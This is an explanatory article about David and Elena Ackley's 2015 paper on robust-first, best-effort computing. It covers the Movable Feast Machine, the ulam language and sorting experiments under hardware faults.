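# "Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor" (2015): David and Elena Ackley on software without guaranteed determinism

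## The paper and the kind of computing it argues against

*Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015) is a paper by David H. Ackley and Elena S. Ackley about programming computers that sometimes make mistakes. They presented it at the thirteenth European Conference on Artificial Life, held in York from 20 to 24 July 2015. It appears on pages 554 to 561 of the *Proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Life 2015*, which Paul Andrews, Leo Caves and colleagues edited for MIT Press. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as growth, reproduction and evolution, in software, machines and chemistry. David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico who has been emeritus since 2018, borrows from that field as an engineer who wants computers that can grow very large and keep working while parts of them fail.

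The "attractor" in the title is a term from the study of dynamical systems for a state, or set of states, that a system tends towards and returns to after small disturbances. "Robust-first" is David Ackley's term for software design that ranks surviving faults above correctness and efficiency. The title implies that software design will settle on robustness once hardware stops guaranteeing flawless execution, whatever priorities programmers began with.

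Ackley and Ackley write in their abstract that people in industry and universities increasingly recognise the drawbacks of ordinary computers, but few have a clear picture of a general-purpose alternative. The Ackleys offer a model of computing called active media. It resembles a probabilistic cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change partly by chance), but they designed it for unlimited growth and serious programming rather than for mathematical convenience. They also discuss programming techniques that draw on living systems, and introduce a new programming language, ulam, through what they call "anecdotal data" from sample programs.

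The word "anecdotal" is accurate, because sample programs can show that somebody has written working software for such a machine, but not that it does better than conventional software at the same job. The Ackleys mention no such comparison in the abstract.

### Processor, memory and a guarantee

Almost every computer in use follows the same basic design, usually named after the mathematician John von Neumann. An active central processing unit (CPU) carries out instructions one after another. The program and its data sit in random-access memory (RAM), a large passive store whose every location the CPU can reach directly. A running program is therefore a long chain of small steps (fetch a number, add it to another, store the sum, compare), each of which relies on the results of earlier steps being correct. Recent chips have several processors sharing one memory, but their designers devote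 a growing amount of circuitry to keeping that memory consistent across processors.

The chain holds because hardware engineers guarantee every link in it. In *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, Ackley (2016) calls this guarantee hardware determinism: the machine follows the rules of logic flawlessly for as long as the program runs, and if for any reason it can't, the whole machine crashes immediately. The crash is important because if the machine always stops before passing on a damaged value, programmers never have to decide what a program should do with one.

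In a shorter summary for the Computing Research Association, Ackley describes determinism as repeatability, meaning that a program run twice on the same inputs will produce the same outputs. This is slightly weaker than requiring the computer to either run flawlessly or halt, since a chip with a design flaw in its division circuit could return the same wrong quotient every time and still be repeatable. The argument against determinism depends on the stricter condition, because that is what lets programmers ignore hardware errors altogether.

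Engineers achieve the guarantee through redundancy. In *Beyond efficiency*, a short essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Ackley (2013) points out that an analog machine could work out how to aim an artillery gun with fewer than ten amplifiers. Early digital machines used thousands for similar work, because they gave each bit its own wire and used amplifiers throughout to suppress errors. Programmers could treat the resulting machine as perfect, but it was expensive and feeble, so they put their effort into making programs fast. In *Robustness in computer science*, a set of lecture slides for a summer school, Ackley (2011) had already called this division of labour a "Faustian Bargain", in which hardware is responsible for reliability and software for efficiency.

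The 2013 essay also named the resulting software "CEO software", for "Correctness and Efficiency Only". Its programmer assumes a completely reliable machine and tries to get the right output as efficiently as possible. A CEO programmer may check every user's input and every missing file, and Ackley takes a stern view of students who leave such checks out. But the programmer doesn't check the machine. Adding two numbers a second time to see whether the sum comes out the same would be pure waste by CEO standards.

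Ackley admits to stating this picture of software "categorically for emphasis". Fault tolerance and software reliability are established research fields, and data centre operators use redundancy to keep their services running. He complains that these techniques rarely reach mass-market computers, and that people in much of computer science, from algorithm design to databases, treat redundancy as something to remove. So CEO software is best understood as a default that specialists depart from when the consequences of failure are serious enough.

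Ackley set out the beliefs behind that default most fully in *The Path to Best Effort* (2018), a work of speculative fiction written as a report from the year 2039 and published under the pseudonym Vaughn Joy Mannon. Its imaginary historian attributes four beliefs to the programmers of our time: a program is either correct or it isn't, efficiency has no downside, size makes no difference, and faults are rare and independent of one another. Because this is fiction, it is evidence only of what Ackley thinks, but it does show how the beliefs support one another. If all wrong outputs are equally bad, there is no reason to ask which of two algorithms gives the better wrong answer. In his 2013 essay, Ackley asked that question about three ways of sorting a deck of cards.

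### Best effort, robustness first

Ackley proposes replacing hardware determinism with best-effort computing. In the summary for the Computing Research Association, he describes hardware whose makers try to get everything right but guarantee nothing. In return, programmers get far more computing power, but they must help keep results correct, for example by having a program recheck its work when it has time to spare. Others have used the phrase too. *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware* (2022), a study of parallel computing by other researchers, cites Ackley's papers and a separate paper titled "Best-effort computing".

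Mannon, the fictional historian, distinguishes best-effort computing from ordinary fault tolerance by what counts as success. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems try to raise the probability of reaching the one strictly correct output. In best-effort computing, an output can be more or less wrong, and a designer may accept small errors to rule out huge ones.

Robust-first computing is the matching order of priorities for programmers. In the abstract of *Robust-First Computing* (2013), a lecture at the University of Central Florida, Ackley explains that robustness requires redundancy while efficiency eliminates it, and proposes to explore computing that emphasises robustness "even over correctness". This is less reckless than it sounds, because correctness still ranks above efficiency. The timeline that accompanies the 2018 fiction lists the conventional order as correct, efficient, robust,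 and the new order as robust, correct, efficient.

Self-stabilization, an older technique that Ackley admires, gives an idea of what the new ranking allows. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised it. A self-stabilizing program keeps moving towards correct behaviour even after something has knocked it into a bad state, though its outputs may be wrong while it recovers. A robust-first programmer accepts those outputs to get a program that recovers, but a CEO programmer can't, because the rest of the system relies on every output being right.

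The third term, indefinite scalability, is the requirement that a computer design be able to grow to any size without fundamental re-engineering. In the 2016 paper, Ackley treats the three ideas as overlapping but distinguishes them by subject. Indefinite scalability concerns hardware and architecture, robust-first computing concerns software and programming, and best-effort computing concerns whole systems and models of computation.

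A robust-first program can run on a machine that could never grow without limit, as Ackley's card-sorting demonstration did on conventional equipment. Somebody could also cover a city with cheap, fallible processors and load them with CEO software. That architecture might be able to grow without limit, but the software would soon produce garbage.

### Why the Internet fails the test

Indefinite scalability means that nothing in a computer's design limits how large the machine can grow. Ackley rules out addresses with a fixed number of digits, for example, and a central clock whose signal takes too long to reach the edges. He doesn't count it against the design if the machine's owner runs out of money, land, power or cooling. In his 2011 slides, he posed the thought experiment of designing a computer that people could build as big as a city or a solar system. He concluded that the machine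 has to run while its builders are still adding to it. Its parts may communicate only with their neighbours, and may refer to each other only by relative position ("two to the left"), since the design can't use global coordinates or unique names.

The rule about neighbours excludes some popular designs for large parallel computers. One is the hypercube, a wiring pattern in which doubling the number of processors adds only one link to the longest route. Any two of about a thousand processors are at most ten links apart, and any two of about a billion are at most thirty. But a solid block of a thousand processors is ten units wide, and a block of a billion is a thousand units wide. Thirty links must span those thousand units, so at least one is more than thirty units long, and the longest link keeps growing as processors are added. Signals travel no faster than light, so the designer can't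 promise a fixed delay per link, and Ackley therefore excludes hypercubes that assume one.

Ackley says that even the Internet can't grow without limit, because each device needs an address and addresses have a fixed length. They are 32 bits long in the older version of the Internet Protocol, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, and 128 bits long in the newer one, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The second number is far beyond any foreseeable need, but Ackley considers practical sufficiency irrelevant, because the principle loses its clarity once designers may argue that a limit is big enough. He adds that, "anecdotally at least", every internal limit causes problems long before anyone reaches it. A system of globally unique names needs some central way to hand them out and look them up, and it lets attackers pose as the holder of somebody else's name.

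This second reply is more persuasive, but it supports a slightly different claim. Forgery and central registries come from names being unique across the whole network, and would remain even if addresses could be any length. The case for relative addressing therefore rests on avoiding global names, and running out of them is a side issue.

As the one exception, Ackley allows that an Internet rebuilt around anycasting could qualify as indefinitely scalable. With anycasting, many machines share a single address, and the network routes each request to one of them, usually one nearby. The address then stands for a service instead of a particular computer, so operators can add machines without limit, although they can offer only a finite number of different services.

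Another candidate is the cellular automaton, a grid of sites that each change state by a rule based only on nearby sites. Fourmilab's *Cellular Automata Laboratory* credits the invention to von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in the late 1940s. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, every site is alive or dead and its next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. The Game of Life is deterministic, meaning that the same neighbourhood always leads to the same next state. In a probabilistic automaton, the rule sets only the odds of each next state, so a dead site with three live neighbours might come alive nine times in ten. Cellular automata are local by construction, which suits Ackley's purpose, but he classes the usual kind as only finitely scalable because its users assume flawless execution. He thinks some probabilistic automata could plausibly be recast in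 indefinitely scalable form. A probabilistic rule isn't sufficient, though, because if all the sites must update at the same instant, the grid still needs a common clock, which is an internal limit.

### Where the paper sits in Ackley's work

David Ackley's interest in what is sacrificed for efficiency goes back to computer security. He recounts on his website that between 1995 and 2006 he and Stephanie Forrest proposed deliberately making programs different from one another so that they would be harder to attack. He says they had difficulty persuading people to accept the idea because each such change made programs somewhat less efficient.

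The argument about scale came later, when Ackley and Cannon (2011) presented *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability* to operating-systems researchers at the HotOS workshop in Napa, California. Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011), in *13th Workshop on Hot Topics in Operating Systems (HotOS XIII)*, record that Ackley won a laptop there for the "most outrageous opinion". "Beyond Efficiency" followed in October 2013 and made the case against CEO software to computer scientists in general. In July 2014 Ackley and T. R. Small brought the project to artificial life researchers with "Indefinitely Scalable Computing = Artificial Life Engineering". Most artificial life programs run in separate worlds with their own rules, which makes results hard to combine. Ackley suggests indefinite scalability as one property that a shared set of rules should have.

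The York paper came a year later, and its reviewers evidently liked it. Hickinbotham and Stepney (2016), in *Editorial/Introduction to the Artificial Life 2015 Conference Special Issue*, explain that the journal *Artificial Life* chose five of the best conference papers, based on the original reviews, and invited extended versions. The Ackleys' contribution to that issue, listed in the dblp bibliography as "The ulam Programming Language for Artificial Life", is twenty pages long. *Trust, but Verify* (2026), a study of best-effort supercomputing for simulations of evolution, still cites the papers of 2011, 2013 and 2014, along with a 2023 paper in which Ackley describes a programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine.

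## Why software without guarantees would settle on robustness

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if somebody nudges it. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor. The inside of the bowl is the attractor's basin, the set of starting points from which the marble ends up at the bottom. A marble on a flat table has no attractor, because it stays wherever the last push left it.

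The Ackleys use the word "attractor" in the title of *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* but not in its abstract, where they describe a "hardware-software renegotiation". The reasoning behind the title has to come from David Ackley's other papers. In them, he argues that hardware makers can't keep guaranteeing flawless execution as machines grow, and that efficient software does badly without that guarantee, so programmers will have to put robustness first. He also thinks lock-in has protected the reliance on guaranteed hardware for decades.

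A simple game between a hardware maker and a programmer illustrates how this could produce an attractor. If the maker guarantees determinism, a programmer who adds redundancy only makes the program slower than its rivals. If programs rely on the guarantee, a maker who drops it sells machines on which they fail. Neither gains by changing alone. The same is true if the hardware is already best-effort and the software already tolerates faults, because a programmer who strips out the redundancy gets garbage and a maker who pays for a guarantee wastes money. In this game there are therefore two stable states with a barrier between them. Computing is currently in the first, and the "robust-first attractor" of the title is the second.

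As it stands, "attractor" is a metaphor, since Ackley and Ackley give no measure of how programming practice moves or what it returns to. But it implies predictions, some of which can be checked.

### How scale wears out a guarantee

The Ackleys base their case against determinism on the number of errors hardware is likely to make. All real hardware has some small chance, *p*, of making an undetected error in each operation. If *N* units each perform *r* operations a second for *T* seconds, the machine performs *NrT* operations and makes *pNrT* undetected errors on average. Once *NrT* exceeds 1/*p*, the software will probably have received at least one wrong value without warning.

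To illustrate with made-up numbers, a processor that performs 10⁹ operations a second and makes one undetected error in 10²⁰ operations will make an error about once every 3,200 years. Its owner can safely ignore the problem. A million such processors working together will make an error about once every 28 hours.

Ackley grants that designers who know a machine's size in advance can make its parts reliable enough for that size. But he argues that they can't do this for a machine that keeps growing, because any fixed error rate will eventually be too high.

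The obvious objection is that modest redundancy can make hardware reliable. If engineers built every processor in triplicate and let the three copies vote, a wrong answer would get through only if two copies failed at once, which happens about 3*p*² of the time, or three times in 10⁴⁰ operations. The million-processor machine would then run for about 10¹⁷ years before an undetected error, several million times the age of the universe. This estimate assumes that the copies fail independently and that the circuit counting the votes never fails, and neither is quite true. The vote also would not catch errors caused by a design flaw shared by all three copies. Even so, tripling the hardware would make undetected errors far rarer.

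Experience with supercomputers also supports the objection. Writing as Mannon, Ackley recalls researchers' fear that a machine performing a billion billion calculations a second would spend most of its time saving its work and restarting after crashes. Engineers have since built such machines, beginning with Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2022, and scientists run conventional programs on them. According to *Trust, but Verify*, some large systems suffer faults daily, and some flagship jobs need around 100 petabytes of fast disk space for their saved copies, but people accept this overhead.

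Ackley answers all this with his rule against "practical sufficiency", by which a limit matters however distant it is. He also applies the rule to Internet addresses. The rule works against triplicated processors, because three copies give a fixed improvement that a growing machine eventually uses up.

It doesn't work against a theorem of the mathematician Péter Gács. He proved that a cellular automaton can compute reliably for any length of time even though every cell misfires at random with some small, fixed probability. In his construction, blocks of cells each simulate one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Blocks of those simulated cells in turn simulate a third, still more reliable one, and so on for as many levels as the computation needs. The cells at the bottom don't have to become more reliable as the machine grows. The construction also works without a common clock, so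 it avoids the internal limit that rules out most cellular automata by Ackley's standards.

Other researchers have tried simpler versions of the same idea. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates* (2013) concerns a grid that only has to store a single bit while some of its cells misfire. Each cell corrects itself by taking a majority vote among its neighbours, and the problem is to find which arrangements of cells make this work. At the same York conference as the Ackleys, Janke and Whitehead (2015) presented *Practical Fault Tolerant 2D Cellular Automata*, a way of converting an existing automaton into a sturdier "meta-CA". The meta-CA reproduces the original's behaviour using redundant cells and extra rules that correct errors. They report that this greatly raises the chance that the automaton stays intact when cells fail with a small probability at each step.

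Ackley could reply that Gács's tower of simulations would take far too many resources to build. It probably would, but that is a practical consideration, and he has ruled out such considerations when his opponents raise them.

He has a better reply, which is that Gács's theorem assumes faults are rare and roughly independent of one another. In the 2018 fiction, Mannon stages a short argument in which the defender of CEO software demands a model of how the hardware fails. The robust-first side refuses to supply one, because best-effort hardware "has the right to fail arbitrarily". If hardware can fail arbitrarily, Gács's theorem no longer applies, but neither does any other assurance. A robust-first program can't recover from a large enough failure either, so its programmer must also hope that faults leave enough of the machine working to repair the rest.

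Gács's automaton survives by constantly repairing its own structure, which makes it robust-first software, so it is also less of a problem for Ackley than it first appears. But the theorem does undermine the idea that *everybody* would have to write such software. In principle, a few specialists could build one self-repairing layer at the bottom, and everyone else could carry on writing CEO software on top.

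The rule against practical sufficiency also fits poorly with the word "attractor". Ackley can define indefinite scalability so that "big enough" never counts, but calling robustness an attractor is a prediction about what programmers and manufacturers will do, and they act on "big enough" every day. The arithmetic shows that hardware determinism must fail at some size, but not that anyone will build a machine of that size before running out of cheaper remedies.

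### What efficient programs do with a wrong answer

Ackley's main evidence that efficient software is fragile is an experiment in which he had three programs sort a shuffled deck of 52 cards by comparing two cards at a time. He then made one in ten comparisons return a random answer. He scored each finished deck by adding up every card's distance from its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a completely reversed deck scores 1,352, and an unsorted deck scores about 900 on average.

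Two of the programs, quick sort and merge sort, are standard efficient methods. Quick sort picks a card and divides the others into those below it and those above, then does the same within each group. If an early comparison goes wrong, a card can land in the wrong half of the deck, and the program never compares it with the other half again. Merge sort combines small sorted piles into larger ones, and it also relies on every earlier comparison being right. The third program, bubble sort, is a slow method that computer scientists like to make fun of. It passes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. A wrong comparison moves a card by only one place, and a later pass will probably put it back.

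Across 1,000 shuffled decks, bubble sort's results were much closer to the right order than those of either efficient program. Ackley then made the faults worse by having the comparison repeat its previous answer half the time, regardless of the cards. Bubble sort's average error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Merge sort had removed less than a third of the disorder in an unsorted deck.

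He also tried the obvious repair of making each comparison six times and taking the most common answer. With independent faults, this made quick sort and merge sort competitive with bubble sort. Ackley dismisses it as "a cheap hack", but it seems fair, because merge sort with this redundancy added does about as much work as bubble sort. Merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons for 52 cards, so making each one six times takes at most 1,494. A plain bubble sort that always makes all its passes needs at least 1,326.

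The two differ when faults repeat. Repeating a comparison six times in a row on a stuck component checks very little, and both repaired programs still scored above 250. Bubble sort did better because it spreads its checks out over time and never moves a card far based on one comparison.

A slow program can still be fragile. Selection sort, which searches the remaining cards for the lowest one and puts it in place, also makes 1,326 comparisons, but it fills each position once and doesn't recheck it. So the experiment supports the claim that removing repeated checks makes a program faster and more fragile, which is narrower than the slogan on Ackley's home page, "efficiency costs robustness".

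Jones and Ackley (2014) followed this up in *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms* by measuring the expected damage from a fault rather than the probability of a perfect final answer. This measure suits Ackley's purpose better because it distinguishes a deck with two neighbouring cards swapped from one that is badly out of order.

Benjamin Danglot, Martin Monperrus and colleagues found much more resilience in ordinary software than the card experiment would suggest. They disturbed ten running programs, for example by adding one to a whole number in the middle of a calculation, and checked whether the final output was still exactly right. In many cases it was. They named the effect "correctness attraction". It is an attractor in something close to the mathematical sense, because the program comes back after being pushed off course.

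The two results are compatible because the fault rates are so different. The main trials in the correctness attraction study disturbed each run once. In Ackley's experiment, a merge sort receives about 25 random answers per deck, and perhaps half of them are wrong. Efficient programs can tolerate many faults that occur alone and still fail badly when faults keep occurring. But this tolerance gives programmers less reason to adopt robust methods when hardware first becomes slightly unreliable, because most of them may not notice the faults.

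### Why the old arrangement has held

In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann said that a future logic of automata would differ from ordinary formal logic by taking account of the length of a chain of operations and allowing each operation a small chance of malfunction. Ackley reads this as a prediction that something else would soon replace hardware determinism, and blames "design lock-in and network effects" for the fact that nothing has. That reading is somewhat generous, because in the passage Mannon quotes, von Neumann describes the theory people would need but does not say when manufacturers would abandon deterministic machines.

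Lock-in is a plausible explanation for determinism's seventy years of dominance. Programmers learn to write for deterministic machines because those are the machines on sale, and manufacturers build them because existing programs need them. But that dominance fits about as well with determinism simply having been the better choice. Cases where something disturbed this arrangement can help distinguish the two explanations.

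One disturbance came from the Internet, which loses packets of data and delivers others out of order. Engineers responded with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which numbers the packets, resends missing ones and gives each program a complete stream, so most programmers never deal with the losses. Ackley lists TCP among the things that keep CEO software going. Another disturbance came when chips gained several processors sharing a memory, and designers added circuitry to keep that memory consistent. A third came when supercomputers began to crash too often, and their operators saved copies of the work and restarted from those.

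In each case, the guarantee of determinism weakened and engineers rebuilt it in a new layer. We would expect this if computing were returning to an attractor, but the attractor here is the old one, in which software relies on that guarantee.

Ackley seems to appreciate how hard it is to get out of that bowl. In *The Path to Best Effort*, a world war, rather than a technical argument, leads programmers to put robustness first. Malware in household electricity meters blacks out much of North America on 17 April 2026, nuclear weapons destroy several great cities, and 130 million people die by the end of the year. Afterwards, companies find it much harder to disclaim liability for damage caused by faulty software in the devices they sell, and public money flows into best-effort machines. Progress is still slow, and in 2039 Mannon calls successful best-effort designs "the exception rather than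 the rule".

There was no war that April day, but the story suggests that Ackley doesn't expect the industry to drift into robust-first computing by small steps. He imagines an event big enough to throw the marble over the ridge between the two bowls.

### Giving up guarantees on ordinary supercomputers

Researchers have since tried a limited form of best-effort computing on conventional machines, to make them faster. Large simulations usually require every process to finish its step and exchange messages before any can begin the next, so the whole machine runs only as fast as its slowest part. In *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, the researchers let each process continue with whatever messages had arrived. With 64 processes, a simulation of evolving digital cells kept 92% of its single-process speed, and a communication-heavy task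 ran up to 7.8 times faster than the synchronised version.

The August 2026 study, *Trust, but Verify*, has a fuller comparison. It used the same kind of evolution simulation and a graph colouring test, in which each point on a grid must have one of three colours, different from those of its neighbours. The researchers gave every process the same amount of work and increased the number of processes from 1 to 64.

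| Measure, from 1 process to 64 | Synchronised | Best-effort |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution simulation: speed retained | 47% | 92% |
| Graph colouring: speed retained | 5% | 64% |
| Graph colouring: growth in solution error | 4.5 times | 1.3 times |

At 64 processes, best effort made the evolution simulation 2.1 times faster and the colouring 12.5 times faster. The colouring also ended with 73% less error, because faster processes had time to fix more of the clashing colours.

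Including a malfunctioning computer in the cluster made the worst message delays and losses up to several orders of magnitude more extreme, but the median across processes barely changed. In a separate project, the researchers ran evolution on a single chip with more than 880,000 processors. In February 2026, part of one row began to corrupt data on its way off the chip, damaging about 5% of the data words copied from that region. Their method of reconstructing family trees from scattered samples could tolerate the loss, so they kept using the chip for another two months.

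One drawback is that running the same program twice no longer gives exactly the same result, which makes debugging and scientific checking harder. Another is that the worst delays grew as the researchers went from 64 processes to 256. Bias is a more serious problem than noise, because averaging doesn't remove it. On the giant chip, the researchers noticed that too many family lines were travelling from the bottom to the top, and traced this to a slight imbalance in how organisms migrated between processors. The 2022 paper raises the possibility that digital organisms could evolve to flood their neighbours' processors with messages.

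These experiments are the best available evidence of a pull away from guarantees, but they test only part of Ackley's argument. The researchers relaxed the guarantees on when and whether messages arrived, but they still assumed that any message that did arrive was intact, and they used ordinary deterministic processors. They also point out that waiting for slow processes becomes a bottleneck well before hardware errors do. So the pull they found comes from efficiency, which Ackley wants programmers to rank last. The researchers recommend best effort for work that already involves chance or approximation, such as evolution or training neural networks, but accept that some fields will keep using reliable machines, for example because regulators require it.

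### Ackley's remarks on AI

Ackley briefly applied his argument to artificial intelligence in 2016, using the field's old division between "neats", who prefer formal and provable methods, and "scruffies", who try whatever works. He wrote that deterministic hardware had given the neats a permanent home advantage, and that it was time they competed without it. A month after the conference, in Wright's blog post *Great Innovative Idea- Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (2016), he warned about computers in general, calling the lack of deep robustness "an increasingly risky proposition" as machines take on more real-world responsibilities. He came closer to AI safety in the 2018 fiction, where Mannon recalls people in the 2010s worrying that a "super genius AI" would wipe out humanity. In the story, hundreds of people are first killed by hacked cars with only basic self-driving features.

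## How active media and the ulam language work

The Ackleys use "active media" to mean what hardware would offer programmers instead of guaranteed flawless execution. An active medium is an abstract description of a machine that doesn't specify how to build it, so programmers can write for the description while engineers implement it in different ways. As in a cellular automaton, data sits on a grid where every site can both store it and act on its surroundings.

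In *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor*, the Ackleys aim for "serious programmability", which makes their kind of machine harder to analyze mathematically. The complete rules of the Game of Life fit in a few sentences, and Gács could prove his theorem about reliable automata because every cell in his grid follows one fixed rule. In the Ackleys' machine, each type of object on the grid has its own rule and anyone can add another, so mathematicians have no single short rule to study. But simple rules are very hard to program with. The Game of Life can in principle carry out any computation, yet building even a small calculator in it means placing thousands of live cells exactly right.

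By 2011, David Ackley and Cannon were already putting programmability well ahead of theoretical neatness and getting the most out of the hardware. According to the passages quoted in High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, they wanted to give programmers restricted but recognisable versions of familiar tools, such as step-by-step code, whole-number arithmetic, and classes and objects. They also anticipated the complaint that such a machine would be too painful to program because its units were too small, and replied, "You might well be right. Let's find out."

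### One event on the Movable Feast Machine

To find out, they proposed the Movable Feast Machine (MFM). Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013), in *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, describe it as being in the spirit of an object-oriented, asynchronous cellular automaton. "Asynchronous" means that the sites don't all update at the same instant. In object-oriented programming, a programmer defines a type of thing once and the program creates as many instances as it needs. In the MFM, the type is an element and each instance is an atom. If Wall is an element, every piece of wall on the grid is a separate Wall atom. An atom occupies one site, and its bits record which element it belongs to along with any data it carries.

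The hardware consists of identical tiles connected to their neighbours. Each tile is a small conventional computer, and Ackley's group had prototype tiles from 2009, though Ackley wrote in 2016 that they had worked mostly in simulation. The tile treats its working memory as a patch of the grid. It also keeps copies of some sites just across its borders, because an atom near the edge needs to see what is on the other side. Then it repeats the same cycle for as long as it has power:

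1. The tile picks one of its own sites at random.
2. It finds the event window, the neighbourhood around that site that the atom there can read and change. If the event could affect sites that a neighbouring tile also holds, the tile must first obtain a lock, which stops the neighbour from using them at the same time.
3. It reads the bits that identify the central atom's element, and runs that element's behaviour program on the window.
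4. It stores the new contents of the window, passes any changes to neighbours that hold copies, and releases the lock.

Suppose a data atom sits on the border between two tiles, and an atom on each side is about to pull it inwards. Without a lock, both events could run at once and leave each tile with its own copy of the data atom. With a lock, one event goes first and the other finds an empty site. Events deep inside a tile don't need a lock. Doubling the width of a patch quadruples its sites but only doubles the length of its border, so tiles with larger patches spend less of their time on locking. Ackley writes that tiles "seek" consistent copies, which is accurate for best-effort hardware because a faulty neighbour might never send its changes.

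The machine has no global clock, so Ackley measures elapsed time in average events per site (AEPS), the total number of events divided by the number of sites. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, DonHopkins explains that many events can run in parallel as long as their windows don't overlap, so distant tiles never need to wait for each other.

The number of events varies a lot from site to site. If every site is equally likely to be picked, then after 1 AEPS (average events per site) about 37% of sites have had no event at all, while others have had two or three. After 10 AEPS, roughly one site in 22,000 still has had none. A programmer can expect a neighbouring atom to act eventually but can't count on it having acted by any particular time.

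Ackley also rules out any design that assumes the whole machine boots or resets all at once. Each tile keeps its control program in memory that survives a loss of power, so a new tile plugged in at the edge of a running machine has what it needs to start by itself.

### Why each rule has to be a program

People usually specify a cellular automaton with a table that lists the next state for every possible neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, a neighbourhood is nine sites of one bit each, so the table has 2⁹, or 512, entries. John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton used 29 states and a neighbourhood of five sites, so its table has about 20 million entries, which is a lot to write by hand but trivial to store.

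An MFM event window holds "thousands of bits", according to Ackley. Even a window of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table listing the new contents for every possible state would be too large to store, so the tile instead runs a short program that works out the new contents of the window from the old.

This program is ordinary sequential code. Nothing else changes the window while it runs, so the window behaves like the passive memory of a conventional computer. Ackley admits that writing these programs is less obvious than conventional programming, but he considers it much more intuitive than writing a rule table.

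The program can also write to any site in the window, whereas a rule in an ordinary cellular automaton changes only the site at the centre. DonHopkins points out that this makes movement much easier. For an object to move one step in an ordinary automaton, the old site must erase it and the new site must create it, each following its own rule. If the sites update at different times, the object can be duplicated or lost. An MFM atom can do both in one event, so no other event can read the half-finished state. Since atoms can move, a job such as storing or sorting data belongs to a pattern of bits that can travel, rather than permanently to a particular piece of hardware.

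This convenience comes with two restrictions for programmers. An event can't use any information stored outside its window, so there are no global variables, no central list of atoms and no way to look up something on the other side of the grid. Anything an atom needs to remember must also fit in its own bits or in those of nearby atoms. Space isn't always tight, though. Ackley (2018) reports in *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* that the atoms inside a digital cell he built had dozens of bits to spare.

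The other restriction is that a program can't assume anything about what the window will contain at its next event. If an atom has an empty site to its east but waits until its next event to move there, another atom may have taken the site by then. Its neighbours may also have gone, or something may have moved the atom itself or rewritten its data. It is therefore sensible for a program to check the window again at every event, which is the sort of repeated checking that CEO software leaves out.

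### The language

The Ackleys created ulam for writing these behaviour programs. It shares its name with Stanislaw Ulam, one of the inventors of cellular automata. Ackley says it has "its own distinct flavors" but that they deliberately made it look familiar to users of conventional object-oriented languages. A programmer declares an element, lists the data its atoms carry, and writes a function called `behave` that the tile runs whenever one of those atoms is at the centre of an event.

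The ulam compiler translates this into C++, and gcc compiles the C++ into machine code that the simulator can load while running. Using C++ lets ulam benefit from decades of work on making C++ fast, and it fits the simulator, which is a C++ implementation of the Movable Feast Machine. Both the simulator and the compiler are free software, and developers can copy the compiler from the code repository *ULAM*.

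A program refers to sites by their position relative to the centre of the event window. The central site is `ew[0]`, where `ew` is the programmer's name for the window, and higher numbers refer to the sites around it. Relative addressing satisfies the ban on global coordinates and lets the same code work on any tile of a machine of any size.

Numbered sites are awkward when the programmer is thinking about shapes. Ackley later added a second language, SPLAT ("Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text"), which extends ulam with rules for changing one two-dimensional pattern into another. He used it to write the digital cell in the 2018 paper.

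### The Fork Bomb, event by event

In ordinary computing, a fork bomb is a malicious or careless program that does nothing except start copies of itself until the computer seizes up. Ackley uses an MFM version as his first example of ulam, and calls it "a complete lout of an element". This is all of its code, apart from a comment at the top:

```
element ForkBomb {
  EventWindow ew;
  Void behave() { ew[1] = ew[0]; }
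}
```

The second line gives the program access to the event window. The third copies the atom at the centre, the Fork Bomb itself, into neighbouring site 1 without checking what was there before.

The comment sets the element's display symbol and colour. It also contains the instruction `\symmetries all`, which makes the machine turn or reflect the window at random before each event. A square grid has eight such orientations, and site 1 lands in each of the four adjacent positions in two of them, so the copy is equally likely to go north, south, east or west.

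Suppose a three-by-three grid starts with one Fork Bomb (F) in the middle and one data atom (D) in the top right corner. The other sites are empty. One possible sequence of four events looks like this:

```
start     event 1   event 2   event 3   event 4
. . D     . . D     . F D     . F F     . F F
. F .     . F .     . F .     . F .     . F .
. . .     . . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
```

In event 1, the tile picks the top left site, which is empty, so nothing happens. In event 2, it picks the centre, and the random orientation puts site 1 to the north, where the Fork Bomb copies itself. In event 3, it picks the new copy, and site 1 is now to the east, where the copy overwrites the data atom. In event 4, the tile picks the centre again and site 1 is again to the north, so the original overwrites the copy it made in event 2 and the grid doesn't change.

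Without the random orientation, site 1 would always be on the same side. If that side were the west, the Fork Bomb would produce a single line of copies stretching west. The random orientation makes the copies spread into a ragged blob instead.

The blob grows more slowly than a conventional fork bomb, in which every copy can keep copying itself until the computer runs out of resources. On the grid, a Fork Bomb surrounded by others can only overwrite its own kind, so the blob grows only at its edge. The edge moves outwards at a roughly steady speed, so the number of copies grows with the square of the elapsed time, not exponentially. The program can still do harm, but locality gives anything further away some time to react.

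### How much determinism is left

Each event still runs ordinary deterministic code on an ordinary processor. In the 2016 paper, Ackley himself asks what the point is if a transition is deterministic. He answers that the determinism lasts only for one short event and affects only one event window, which is "tiny by traditional programming standards".

The machine as a whole isn't deterministic in the sense of repeatability, which is how Ackley used the word in Wright's blog post. Two runs from the same starting grid will pick different sites in a different order. Behaviour programs can also use chance. One element in Ackley's 2011 slides copies itself with a probability of one in a thousand when it finds an empty neighbour.

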